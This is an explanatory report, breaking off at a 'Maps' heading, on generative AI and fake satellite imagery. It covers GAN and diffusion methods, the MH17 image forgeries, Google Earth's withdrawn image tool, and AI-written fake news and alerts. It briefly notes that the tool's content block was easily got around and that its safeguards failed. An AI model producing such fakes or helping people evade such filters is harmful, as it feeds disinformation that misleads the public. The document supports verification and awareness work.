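# Dual-Use Risks of Generative AI in Mapping and Remote Sensing: Fake Imagery, Deepfakes and Malicious Code

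## How satellite images and maps are made, and why people trust them

Remote sensing is the measurement of the Earth's surface from a distance, mostly from satellites and aircraft. Its best-known product is the satellite image, a picture of the ground recorded from orbit. Analysts combine these images with roads, borders and census counts in a geographic information system (GIS), software that stores, analyses and displays data tied to places. Many of the maps people use are made with GIS. Over the past decade, researchers have started using generative models in this work. These models are trained on examples and produce new text, images, video or code resembling them. They can estimate what the ground looked like under a cloud, but they can also draw a bomb crater that never existed. Specialists call a technology dual-use when people can use it for good or for harm.

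Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) surveyed large models trained on geographic data in *Research on the Spatial Data Intelligent Foundation Model*, written for the China chapter of ACM SIGSPATIAL, an association of computer scientists who work on spatial data. The security problems they list include false news reports, social media posts, images and videos; malicious code and network attack tools, which could leak data or paralyse systems; and deepfakes, meaning generated or AI-altered images, videos or recordings that pass for real. The passage is short and gives no cases, but it defines the subject well by covering both forged images and computer attacks. Maps and satellite images reach people through software, so someone who wants to mislead them can tamper with either the image or the system that delivers it.

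### From sensor to screenshot

A satellite camera measures light. Snow reflects up to 90% of sunlight and the ocean about 6%, and every material reflects some wavelengths more than others, according to NASA's *What is Remote Sensing?*. Instruments therefore record light in several bands, or slices of the spectrum, some of which the eye cannot see. The camera on the American satellite Landsat 8 has nine bands, and MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites, has 36. The instrument stores one number for each pixel in each band. An 8-bit number can represent 256 shades and a 16-bit number 65,536, and the extra shades help distinguish clear water from slightly muddy water.

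Pixel size is the width of ground that one pixel covers. It is 250 metres to 1 kilometre for MODIS and 30 metres for most Landsat 8 bands. Companies sell much finer images, and the reseller UP42, on its *Planet* page, offers some with 50-centimetre pixels. A house is smaller than one 30-metre pixel, while a lorry fills dozens of 50-centimetre pixels. A camera that captures fine detail covers a narrow strip of ground, so Landsat 8 takes 16 days to return to the same spot, while MODIS takes one or two. Dense cloud also blocks any camera that depends on sunlight. Because of these limits, there may be no sharp image of a given town on a given afternoon.

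The raw numbers do not reach the public. The European Space Agency (ESA), which operates the Sentinel-2 satellites, withholds the first three stages of their data, according to ESA's *Products and Algorithms*. What users get is a corrected product, with pixels of 10, 20 or 60 metres depending on the band, and ESA's *Sentinel-2 MSI User Guide* sets out how the correction works. The file stores reflectance, roughly the share of incoming sunlight that the ground and the air above it send back. A user who wants the light that actually reached the sensor, the radiance, computes it:

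radiance = reflectance × cos(θ) × E × U / π

Here θ is the Sun's angle from the vertical, E is the strength of sunlight in that band, and U corrects for the Earth's changing distance from the Sun. A field of constant reflectance sends up about 42% less light when the Sun is 60 degrees from the vertical than when it is at 30, so the file must include the Sun's angle. ESA has also changed its calculations over time. In January 2022 it shifted all stored values by a fixed amount per band and multiplied the readings of one Sentinel-2 satellite by 1.011 in some bands, because its twin's readings had been brighter. Every genuine satellite image has gone through calculations like these, so processing alone doesn't show that an image is fake.

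The next step is to correct positions. A camera that views a hill at a slant records the top in the wrong place. In a process called orthorectification, software uses a digital elevation model, a grid of ground heights, to move each pixel to its proper spot on a map. Planet, which sells images from a large fleet of small satellites, does this with height grids whose points are 30 to 90 metres apart, and uses known points on the ground to fix the location. Its current small satellites measure the ground at intervals of 3.8 to 4.2 metres, and the company resamples the images to 3-metre pixels. Planet records both figures, but a caption that gives only the pixel size of the finished product overstates the camera's resolution.

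An analyst can then turn the image into a map. Software sorts the pixels into categories such as forest, water or built-up land by their values in the different bands, either unaided or using known examples the analyst has marked. The analyst then loads the result into a GIS with other layers. By this point, people have chosen the categories, any training examples and the projection used to show the round Earth on a flat map.

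Each file also comes with metadata, which describes the image. Planet's metadata includes the time of capture, the satellite's identifier, the height and direction of the Sun, the angle of the camera and the share of the scene covered by cloud. Planet's *Items and Assets* explains that the time of capture is separate from the time of publication. Anyone who confuses the two will misdate the image.

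Most people never open this file. Software makes a picture for people to view by combining the red, green and blue bands and discarding the others. One Sentinel-2 tile takes up about 500 megabytes, according to ESA's *Data products*, whereas Planet's standard preview is a reduced image 256 pixels wide. A newsroom crops the colour picture, adds arrows and labels and posts it, and a reader takes a screenshot. The screenshot has no infrared band and no coordinates that software can read, and its date is the day the reader took it.

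Uploading does similar damage to ordinary photographs. A phone embeds the date, the camera settings and often the location in each picture, in a format called EXIF. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020) warns that such data can reveal a great deal about the person who took the picture. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, tested social media sites in 2016 and found that some of the most popular dropped important metadata on upload. Privacy is one reason. Another, according to *Getting to the source*, a post about video by the forensic software company Magnet Forensics, is that the platform builds a new file from the upload without copying the old metadata.

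The original record usually survives in the supplier's catalogue, but the copy in circulation has no link back to it. Provenance records, which are verifiable histories that accompany a file, are meant to restore that link.

### What generative models do

Much of the older software in remote sensing classifies images by estimating the probability of a label y, such as "forest", given an image x, written p(y|x). Wang and colleagues contrast this with generative models, which learn p(x), the probability of the image itself. A classifier has to label every image, even one unlike anything in its training data, whereas a model of p(x) can give such an image a low probability and so flag it as unusual. A model that has learnt which images are likely can also produce new, plausible ones.

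A generative adversarial network (GAN), a design introduced in 2014, consists of two networks that engineers train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator distinguishes generated images from real ones. *When Geoscience Meets Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Hadid, Chakraborty and Busby, 2024) describes how a GAN learns to make artificial earthquake recordings. One training step adjusts the discriminator to score real recordings higher than generated ones, on average, by as wide a margin as possible. The other adjusts the generator to raise the scores of its recordings. The two steps alternate until the discriminator can no longer score the two kinds of recording very differently.

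A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and a written description can steer the result. Engineers train the model by adding noise to real images and teaching a network to estimate the noise they added. Wang and colleagues show four pictures from Stable Diffusion, a well-known diffusion model, that resemble satellite images at first sight but have street layouts that match no real city. The model had learnt how cities look from above, but nothing required it to reproduce the layout of a particular one.

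Language models do the equivalent with text. They are trained on very large amounts of writing, and they build an answer piece by piece by computing which word or fragment is likely to come next. Because the training text includes programs, they also write code. The text they produce can be false even when it is likely. In tests that Wang and colleagues describe, ChatGPT and GPT-4 misread the names of lesser-known places called Washington or San Jose because the famous ones dominate the training data. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running code and using tools.

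### Honest uses of made-up images

Clouds and long gaps between satellite passes leave holes in the satellite record, and generative models can fill them. Wang and colleagues also mention simulating how a place would look on another date or in other weather, sharpening coarse images, making more detailed maps and automatically describing what an image shows. They expect such output to lower the cost of data. Hadid and colleagues add removing haze and restoring damaged images.

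Generative models can also supply training data for rare events, which leave few real examples to learn from. The earthquake GAN exists because detection software improves when engineers add artificial recordings to real ones, and the same reasoning applies to satellite images of collapsed bridges or flooded suburbs. A model that can redraw a town in other weather can in principle redraw it under water, which would give emergency planners images to rehearse with before a real flood. Researchers have also used a GAN to simulate how small and medium-sized Indian cities might grow. Hadid and colleagues note that such simulations are hard to validate, since there are no photographs of a future city to compare them with.

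*Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of dual use with encryption, which protects stored files but also lets extortionists lock them. With satellite images, the two uses can be even closer, because the same image can serve both. A scientist might estimate how a district looked on a cloudy day in June, which is sound practice as long as the image is labeled an estimate. If someone crops out the label and posts the image as a photograph of that day, it becomes a fake, though its pixels are unchanged. A detector, meaning software that classifies images as real or fake, would classify both versions the same way.

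### Who relies on satellite images, and why they believe them

News organisations, aid groups, governments and scientists all act on satellite images. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American supplier Maxar gave the Ukrainian government sharp images for free, and aid groups used satellite images to decide where help should go. Bo Zhao of the University of Washington, whose team had made false images of Tacoma with a GAN, describes this in Open Forum's *Data literacy is the best weapon against fake satellite images*. Others had to pay. Zhao gives a price, now some years old, of US$22.50 per square kilometre for a daily image from one Maxar satellite, or roughly US$2,400 for one image of the city of Paris. Media companies bought images of wrecked bridges and apartment blocks, and few images of humanitarian corridors appeared online.

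Zhao writes of the "apparent authority" of a satellite photograph. Part of that authority surely comes from the expense. For decades only states and a handful of companies could put a camera in orbit, so a picture from space came from an institution. Brady Africk, an analyst who works with public sources, told DW for its *Fact check* (2026) on fake images of the Iran war that many people assume satellite images are hard to fake because they are hard to capture. He disagrees. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that most people know so little about such images that almost no one would notice a small change. These are practitioners' judgements, not survey results, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Few readers know how an oil terminal looks from 500 kilometres up, so they are less likely to notice an error there than a hand with six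 fingers.

During the Iran war, many commercial suppliers restricted public access to their sharpest satellite images so that armed forces could not use them for targeting. This also made fakes harder to expose, because sceptics could no longer compare them with those genuine images.

### The MH17 images

On 17 July 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later the Russian defence ministry showed the press satellite images that appeared to implicate Ukraine. The ministry claimed that one pair showed a Buk anti-aircraft missile launcher at a Ukrainian base on 14 July that had gone by the 17th, and that another image showed two Buk launchers in a field on the day of the crash.

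Bellingcat, a group that works from publicly available material, concluded in *Forensic analysis of satellite images* (2015) that the ministry had falsified the dates and that someone had edited the pictures in Photoshop. With money from readers, the group then bought a commercial satellite image of the base taken at 11:08 local time on 17 July, within 36 minutes of the time printed on the Russian picture. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) shows the two side by side. In the purchased image, the launcher is still in its usual place. The Russian pictures show vegetation and worn patches in the grass that were gone by 2 July, and the patches match a Google Earth image of 30 May. Bellingcat dated the pictures to early June. The ground evidence supports a somewhat wider range, from the end of May to the start of July, but either way the pictures were weeks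 old on the day of the crash. The ministry had answered earlier criticism by insisting that its images were "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time", which Bellingcat took to rule out an innocent mix-up.

Critics objected that Bellingcat had used a simple online tool to look for the editing. Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016), at an American research centre on weapons proliferation, repeated the analysis with Tungstène, a professional forensic program, and found heavy alteration. One cloud over the base was almost certainly edited or added, and the only motive they could think of for adding it was to hide ground that might have revealed the date. In the picture of the field, the fine-grained noise around the two launchers was more like that of the labels pasted on top than that of the surrounding ground. They could not tell whether someone had inserted the launchers or only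 sharpened them, because the ministry had released only low-quality copies and much of the metadata was missing from the file. The ministry said it had blurred the field to hide how sharp its satellite's camera was. That is a believable military reason, but the blurring also removed detail that an outside examiner needed. Dill and colleagues asked Russia to give the originals to the international investigators.

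The District Court of The Hague later found that a Buk missile fired from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi brought the aircraft down, according to its *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022). Just Security reports that the court also found that Russia had fabricated evidence against Ukraine more than once. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing and for the further suffering its denials and obstruction caused the families, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025).

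The forgers took real satellite images, changed the dates and retouched parts by hand, without a generative model. The false date was the most effective part of the deception and the hardest for forensic software to expose, because a wrong caption does not change the pixels. A second satellite image, which Bellingcat had to raise money to buy, exposed the false date. Editing has become much easier since 2014. DW reports that anyone can now use AI tools to add fake damage to a real image from Google Earth or Bing Maps.

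## How generative models create and alter satellite images

The MH17 forgers had to start with real satellite images. In 2021, Bo Zhao's team at the University of Washington showed that a GAN could produce a satellite image of a particular neighbourhood from its street map alone. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for much of this work, and general-purpose image editors can now change a real satellite image from a typed sentence. Google offered such an editor inside Google Earth for about a day in the summer of 2026.

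### Tacoma in the style of Beijing

Zhao's neighbourhood was in Tacoma, a port city near Seattle. His team gathered maps and satellite images of Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing, according to the University of Washington (2021). They trained a model on the data from either Seattle or Beijing, then used it to turn a map of Tacoma into a satellite image. Seattle resembles Tacoma in terrain and land use, while Beijing differs in both. The Seattle version shows low buildings and greenery, and the Beijing version shows taller buildings that cast dark shadows. In both, the roads and buildings are laid out much as they are in the real Tacoma.

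Location spoofing, or putting false things in real places, is older than computers. Mapmakers have long hidden invented "paper towns" in their maps to protect their copyright. In the 1970s, an official Michigan highway map showed two fictional towns, Beatosu and Goblu, whose names came from slogans for the highway director's old university.

The Tacoma images came from a CycleGAN, a type of GAN that translates pictures from one style into another. To see what it adds, it helps to start with the two formulas behind an ordinary GAN. Each is a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Abady, Cannas and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite* *Images*, give them in this form:

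generator loss = average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

discriminator loss = −average of log(1 − D(G(z))) − average of log(D(x))

Here z is random noise, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, and x is a real image. D is the discriminator's score, which runs from 0 for "certainly fake" to 1 for "certainly real". If a generated image scores 0.1, the generator's loss is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If training raises the score to 0.9, the loss falls to log 0.1, or about −2.3. The discriminator's loss moves the other way. It is about 0.21 when real images score 0.9 and fakes score 0.1, and about 1.39 when every image scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Engineers call these opposing objectives the adversarial loss.

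On its own, the adversarial loss can't produce a picture of Tacoma. It rewards any image that could pass for a satellite image of Beijing, so a generator could ignore the map and draw the same convincing Beijing block every time. A CycleGAN prevents this by training two generators in opposite directions. One, G, turns maps into satellite images. The other, F, turns satellite images into maps. Each has its own discriminator, and a third loss ties them together:

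cycle loss = average of |F(G(m)) − m| + average of |G(F(s)) − s|

In this formula, m is a map, s is a satellite image, and the vertical bars mean the difference between two pictures, added up over all their pixels. The first term measures how well F can recover the original map from the image generated by G. The second term measures the same thing for a satellite image converted to a map and back. Training minimises the sum of the two adversarial losses and the cycle loss, with the cycle loss multiplied by a weight that the engineers choose.

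The cycle loss keeps the roads in place. If G drew a road 50 metres too far east, F would put it 50 metres too far east on the recovered map, and the loss would rise. But a street map doesn't show how many storeys a building has, what colour its roof is or whether trees line the pavement, so G can change all of these without making the map harder to recover. The adversarial loss pushes G to match the real images that the discriminator trained on, so a model trained on Beijing puts Beijing-style towers on Tacoma's building plots. Because the cycle loss is only a penalty, G can still make small errors if they make the picture more convincing. That fits the university's description of the roads and buildings as "similar".

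The streets in the Beijing-style picture match a street map of Tacoma, so a viewer would need a real satellite image or some knowledge of the city to see that the towers are wrong. Zhao's team expected casual viewers to blame the odd colours and shadows on poor image quality, so they looked for statistical traces that software could find.

Zhao also saw honest uses for the technique, provided the maker labels the result as a simulation. Abady and colleagues apply the same principle to software that removes clouds, adds colour or turns data from one kind of sensor into an image resembling another's. They class the results as synthetic even when the purpose is harmless, because the pixels don't come directly from a sensor, and they think users should know where such images came from.

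### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

A GAN's generator makes its image in a single pass. A diffusion model takes many small steps, and its training has no discriminator, only the task of estimating the noise that engineers have added to real images. For each pixel, the noisy value is:

noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a sets how much of the original remains. At a = 1 there is no noise, and as a approaches 0 there is nothing else. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and its loss is:

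denoising loss = average of (noise added − noise estimated)²

For example, if a pixel's original value is 0.6, the noise is −0.4 and a = 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = 0.24. If the network estimates the noise as −0.3, the squared error is 0.01. Working backwards from that estimate gives an original value of 0.525, close to the true 0.6. Training repeats this over a very large number of images at every level of noise.

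The network is trained only to estimate the noise in an image, but to do that it needs some idea of what images usually look like. A faint grey line running straight through heavy noise, for example, is more likely to be a road than a chance pattern, so a network trained on enough satellite images will leave the line out of its noise estimate.

The software generates an image from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise as if it covered a real scene and removes a little of it, so a scene gradually emerges. Large shapes such as coastlines and main roads form first, and fine texture forms last.

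Some newer models use a variant called flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction from noise to image instead of the noise. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) used both kinds. Their project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States produced a collection of 8,500 real and 9,910 fake overhead images for testing detectors. Seven of the eight generators they used for complete scenes were diffusion models, and the other was a GAN.

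### Steering the picture

A model trained only to remove noise would produce a random scene. Engineers control the scene by giving the network extra information at each step, a practice called conditioning. The training loss stays the same, but the network now estimates the noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the condition together. If the condition contains useful information about the image, using it improves the estimate, so the network learns to follow it.

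The most common condition is text. Engineers pair each training image with a caption, and another network converts the caption into numbers. Arndt and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, write the captions for their satellite images, with descriptions of objects, land cover and surroundings. When the model later generates a picture, the software usually computes the noise twice, once with the caption and once without, and combines the two:

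noise removed = estimate without caption + w × (estimate with caption − estimate without caption)

With w = 1, this is the estimate with the caption. A larger w exaggerates the difference the caption makes, so the image follows the caption more closely but varies less from one attempt to the next.

A map can specify where every street goes more easily than a caption such as "a river beside a railway". In a design called ControlNet, engineers copy part of a trained network and train the copy to process a map or an outline drawing. The copy's output feeds into the original network, which stays unchanged. During training, the map and the satellite image show the same place, so the network can use the map to locate the edges of roads and buildings under the noise. As with Zhao's CycleGAN, the layout comes from the map and the model generates the rest.

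Satellite images also come with acquisition data, such as coordinates, date, cloud cover and pixel size. These are useful conditioning inputs for a generative model because they help predict what the image looks like. A car about 4.5 metres long spans nine pixels at a pixel size of 0.5 metres and less than one at 10 metres. A network that receives the pixel size doesn't have to infer this scale.

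DiffusionSat and GeoSynth are diffusion models adapted to satellite images, and they differ mainly in the inputs that guide them. DiffusionSat takes text and acquisition data. GeoSynth takes text and a control picture, such as a street map, and can also use the location, which affects the general look of the scene. For their collection, Arndt and colleagues made versions of both by further training Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older general image model, on images from four commercial satellites. These versions therefore build on what Stable Diffusion had already learnt from ordinary pictures.

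Arndt and colleagues also tried general models with no special training on satellite images. They gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two versions of the more recent Flux 2 captions picked at random from descriptions of real satellite images, and put the results in the same collection as those of the specialised models. General models can presumably do this because the pictures they trained on include views from above. A caption doesn't hold enough information to fix the position of each street, so the models produce a plausible town rather than a particular real one, as with the Stable Diffusion pictures in the previous section, whose streets matched no real city.

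Most false claims that use satellite images are about a specific place, such as a particular base or hospital, at a specific time. An image of an invented town is of little use as evidence for such a claim, since anyone can compare it with a map. A map-conditioned model avoids this problem, as does altering a real image of the place, which takes much less invention.

### Redrawing part of a real image

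In inpainting, a model redraws a marked part of an image to fit its surroundings. Arndt and colleagues did this with RSPaint, a diffusion model made for satellite images. A person marks the region to change, which produces a mask. The model then generates new content for that region, conditioned on the rest of the image. Finally, software assembles the result in one of two ways.

One is to keep the model's whole output. In that case every pixel has passed through the model, including those outside the mask, even though they may look the same as before. The other is to cut out the new part and place it in the untouched original. At the edge the software mixes the two:

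final pixel = α × new pixel + (1 − α) × original pixel

Here α is 1 inside the mask, 0 well outside it and between 0 and 1 along the border. Outside that border, every pixel of the altered image is identical to the real one. Finding the altered part of an image with software is therefore a different task in each case. Arndt and colleagues included both, along with older methods such as copying an object from one photograph into another.

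To alter a real satellite image, a model has to generate only a small part of it. An image 1,024 pixels wide and high, with 0.5-metre pixels, covers a square 512 metres across. A crater 30 metres wide would fit in a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, about 0.3% of the total. A model that generates a whole scene has to produce a connected street network, buildings that belong together and shadows that fall the same way. In an altered image, nearly all of these come from the original photograph, and the area around the patch gives the model the direction of the light and the colour of the soil. Checking the street layout will not reveal the change, because the layout is real.

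A case from the Iran war shows the strength and weakness of this method. Someone took a real Google Earth view of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025, and added AI-generated damage. According to Deepfake Watch's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, the picture circulated as a strike on a site in Qatar and had more than 950,000 views before fact-checkers addressed it. Every parked car was in the same place as in the original, which exposed the fake, but only because the original was public and someone thought to look for it. Later satellite images showed that the Bahrain base had been damaged, though not in the way the fake depicted, as NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reported.

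### What the models get wrong

Scale is one persistent problem. When a PC Gamer writer had Google's image model put tanks on a street near home, some of them came out as large as buildings, according to *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone*. A tank is roughly 10 metres long, so it should span about 20 pixels in an image with 0.5-metre pixels and about three in a Planet image with 3-metre pixels. A general model that receives only a picture and a sentence has to infer the scale from the houses and roads. Models that also take the pixel size as an input don't have to infer it, but they may still get the scale wrong.

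Fake satellite images can also have flawed textures. Arndt and colleagues examined earlier collections, including Zhao's, and found images that were convincing as overhead views but had blurred surfaces, repeated patterns and inconsistent small details. One likely cause in diffusion models is compression. Stable Diffusion 2.1 works on a compressed version of the image, in which a few numbers represent each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and a separate network expands the result at the end. At 0.5 metres per pixel, such a block is 4 metres wide, roughly the length of a small car, so the compressed version can hold little detail about small objects.

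These flaws are a poor guide to future fakes. Arndt and colleagues had reason to pick out weak examples because they were arguing for a new collection, and the collections they criticised mostly used older generators. They also write that fake satellite imagery can now pass inspection by eye. Errors such as tanks the size of apartment blocks make an image suspect, but their absence doesn't show that it is real.

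A more stubborn limit is that general image models produce only red, green and blue. A Sentinel-2 product has 13 bands, so an ordinary generated picture lacks ten of them. Abady and colleagues point out that methods built for normal photographs often don't work on satellite data for this reason, and that researchers have developed special generators in response. Specialists can overcome the limit by training on the right data. Radar is a further obstacle, because a crater painted into a colour picture doesn't appear in a radar image of the same place. Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud.

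Missing infrared data is an obvious warning to an analyst who has the original file, but it doesn't help newspaper readers, because real satellite images also have only three bands by the time a newspaper publishes them.

### The Google Earth tool

On 30 July 2026 Google added a "create image" button to the web version of Google Earth. Users zoomed in on a place and typed what they wanted to see. The tool ran on Nano Banana 2, Google's image model, which can change objects in a picture while leaving the rest mostly unchanged. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026), a Google product manager who helped launch the tool, suggested that teachers could show a class Pompeii before the eruption and architects could fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops. He also suggested using it to make illustrated fact sheets about landmarks, previews of unbuilt houses and fantasy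 versions of favourite places.

According to Google's help page for the tool, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the software started with the current map view and redrew it to match the user's text. Users could then ask for further changes, but they could save the result only in their own Google Earth projects and could not download it. The basic approach was the same as in inpainting, where the model changes what stands on a real location, except that the user typed a sentence instead of drawing a mask.

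Critics and journalists tested it within hours. Henk van Ess, a Dutch researcher who specialises in open sources, made pictures of refugees near the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused", he told NPR. NPR's own reporters made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol under water. Matt Korda, who studies nuclear weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, made a false Russian missile silo next to a real one. He published the two side by side in the federation's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) and challenged readers to tell them apart.

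The news agency AFP tested Google's satellite image tool on 31 July. According to its story in The Straits Times, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026), the tool produced fake images of an explosion in Paris, a bomb crater in Russia, an Islamic State training ground in Syria, floods across Bangladesh and a suspicious-looking warehouse full of vans in Georgia, one of the American states that Donald Trump has falsely accused of widespread election fraud. *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (Axios, 2026) describes how an Axios reporter used the tool to add fake missile sites to images of Iran and craters to an American air base.

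Google had said that the tool blocked pictures on "harmful topics", but there is little evidence that it blocked anything. Deepfake Watch reports that BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, ran into a block but could easily get around it. Deepfake Watch doesn't specify which requests failed. Van Ess met no refusals. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* reports that a journalist could still add a nuclear plant to imagery of Iran after Google's statement. Harmful images are hard to block partly because the harm often isn't visible in the request. Urban planners routinely draw power stations, and whether such a drawing is harmful depends on the country and on the caption that someone adds later.

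On 31 July, a day after the launch, Google withdrew the tool. It said geospatial professionals had used the tool for "a range of useful purposes", but people were also sharing screenshots of images that appeared to break its rules. Google said it would work on "stronger guardrails". AFP found that the button was gone.

### The arguments over the tool

Google's main defence was that nobody had tampered with Google Earth itself. The generated pictures did not appear on the map that other users saw, and they carried watermarks. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, wrote that Google used only invisible watermarks. This is probably wrong, because Google's help page lists both a visible and an invisible mark, and Tech Brew saw a visible Gemini mark on every image. Tech Brew also found that the visible mark was easy to crop out. The invisible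 mark, SynthID, only helps people who check for it, and Korda thought that hardly any casual viewer would.

The claim that the map was intact is correct, since anyone who opened Google Earth and went to the spot would still have seen the real image. But few people check. Investigators publish screenshots of Google Earth as proof of where and when something happened, and to a reader, a screenshot of the archive looks the same as a screenshot of an image made with the "create image" button. Google conceded in its statement that the pictures spread through screenshots.

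Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* quotes van Ess as saying of Google's vast archive of dated pictures that "Dated is the whole trick." If people know when a picture was taken, they can prove when something appeared. Bellingcat had relied on this archive when it examined the MH17 images. In van Ess's view, Google was now making fakes "inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true". He told BBC Verify that such a fake didn't even have to be convincing, because it "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on".

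Pixel Envy acknowledges that anyone could already take a screenshot of Google Earth and change it with another image editor, but argues that building the editor into Google Earth made the job easier. The forger of the Bahrain picture had used the older method months earlier. Jake Godin, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, told NPR that the tool was "just streamlining the process" and that he expected more fakes as a result. Regular users could make only a couple of images a day, according to PC Gamer. That would slow a casual prankster, but a paid plan at $75 to $150 a month would be cheap for an organised campaign.

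Critics also worried that the tool would discredit genuine images. Van Ess pointed out that an official could now dismiss a real photograph of an atrocity as AI without ever using the tool: "He needs everyone to know the tool exists." Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. OSINTtechnical, an account on X with nearly 2 million followers, wrote of "immediate, catastrophic damage to the credibility of satellite imagery". That claim is too strong for a tool that lasted about a day, and nobody had measured the damage.

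GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies pictures from conflicts, went further and suggested that making disinformation might be the tool's only practical use. This is hard to reconcile with the planning and teaching uses that Google described, but those don't need images that could pass for real satellite images. An architect's client already knows that the shopping district hasn't been built, so an obviously drawn picture would work nearly as well and be much less useful to a forger.

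Korda also raised the possibility that governments might use the same technology to hide things. Censors have usually blurred military sites or painted over them, which tends to attract attention. In 2018 Korda reported that the Russian mapping service Yandex had revealed the locations of more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey by blurring them. A generative model could replace a missile silo in an image with ordinary-looking farmland. Korda thinks this would not fool another country's military intelligence, but it could mislead researchers who depend on public maps. Google's button did not make this possible, since it never changed the shared map, but a company that controlled a mapping platform could make such changes without offering any tool to the public.

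The published examples came mostly from people who wanted to show what could go wrong. Hong writes that users made false images "meant for disinformation", but the two examples given, a nuclear plant in Iran and refugees near the US border, match van Ess's demonstrations. GeoConfirmed reported seeing people invent military positions and relabel buildings as schools, and called some of this experimenting. None of these reports describes a fake that fooled a large audience before Google withdrew the tool. They do show that the safeguards failed on foreseeable requests.

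Google described the withdrawal as temporary, and Android Authority's *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (2026) reported that the company planned to bring the tool back with stricter safeguards. Google had not answered Hong's question about the tool's return when the article appeared on 7 August. There was no sign by early December 2026 that the tool had returned. Google's (2026) release notes for Google Earth, which run to 30 November, do not list a relaunch, but this is weak evidence because they do not list the original launch either.

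## Fake news reports, alerts, maps and video about real places

Most people see satellite images in news reports or social media posts, alongside captions, maps or videos. Generative models can make all of these too. One such fake, a picture of a wrecked railway bridge, stopped trains in northern England in December 2025.

### News reports

A language model can write a false local news report from just a place name and a claim, but a true article is a better starting point because it already has the right names and tone. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write false versions of ten true articles from South African outlets. One true article reported that a provincial police commissioner had accused senior officials of working with a criminal syndicate. The false version kept the accusation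 but added unnamed insiders who attributed it to a grudge over a missed appointment.

The researchers asked 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries to rate all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). Despite their local knowledge, the South Africans rated the false articles less accurately than the others did. Their ratings were off by 62% of the largest possible error, compared with 55% for the others. They rated the true articles more accurately, with an error of 40% compared with 52%. They also gave higher ratings overall, so they may just have been more willing to believe the news. The sample was small, and most participants were aged 18 to 24.

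Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, ran a much larger test with 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Each person read eight headlines about the war in Ukraine, four true and four false, without knowing that AI had written half of each kind. On a four-point scale of how real they seemed, the true headlines averaged 2.60 and the false ones 2.15, but readers still rated false headlines "mostly" or "completely real" 34% of the time. AI-written and human-written headlines were rated about equally real, averaging 2.40 and 2.34 across true and false headlines. Readers in countries that border Russia or Ukraine answered much like everyone else.

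On this evidence, language models write false text about as convincingly as people do. Their advantage for propagandists is that they can produce it cheaply in many languages. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that readers couldn't reliably distinguish human writing from that of any of six language models, including some small enough to run on a good home computer. A company can therefore make its model refuse to write false reports, but that won't stop someone who runs their own model.

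Clumsy grammar is no longer a useful warning sign. The remaining signs are in the content, where a report may cite an unnamed insider, describe an event that no other outlet covers, or confuse a small town with a famous namesake. Readers have to check the report against another source to catch these errors.

### Alerts in Iran and Israel

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many Iranians couldn't make that check. Israel sent evacuation notices to residents of Tehran, some with vague or inaccurate descriptions of the areas at risk, and some in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. According to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside the state's own. People had to work out whether each warning was real, because acting on a false alert or ignoring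 a genuine one could put them in danger.

A fake alert needs little more than a place, a time, an instruction and the style of an official notice. The best way to check one is with the agency named as the sender, which can confirm whether it issued the warning, but people who are offline can't do this. The text is so short that it is hard to establish whether a language model wrote it.

Older methods that don't require AI also worked. From 13 June, random calls from foreign numbers played Iranians a recorded message in Persian telling them to stock up on emergency food and first-aid supplies, according to Iranian media reports cited in The Asia Business Daily's *"Do Not Answer Foreign Calls"*. Iran in turn sent Hebrew alerts to thousands of Israeli phones, warning people to stay out of bomb shelters because militants planned to attack those inside, according to the journalists Myers, Odenheimer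 and Solomon. Language models mainly remove the need to find someone who writes the other side's language well.

### Maps

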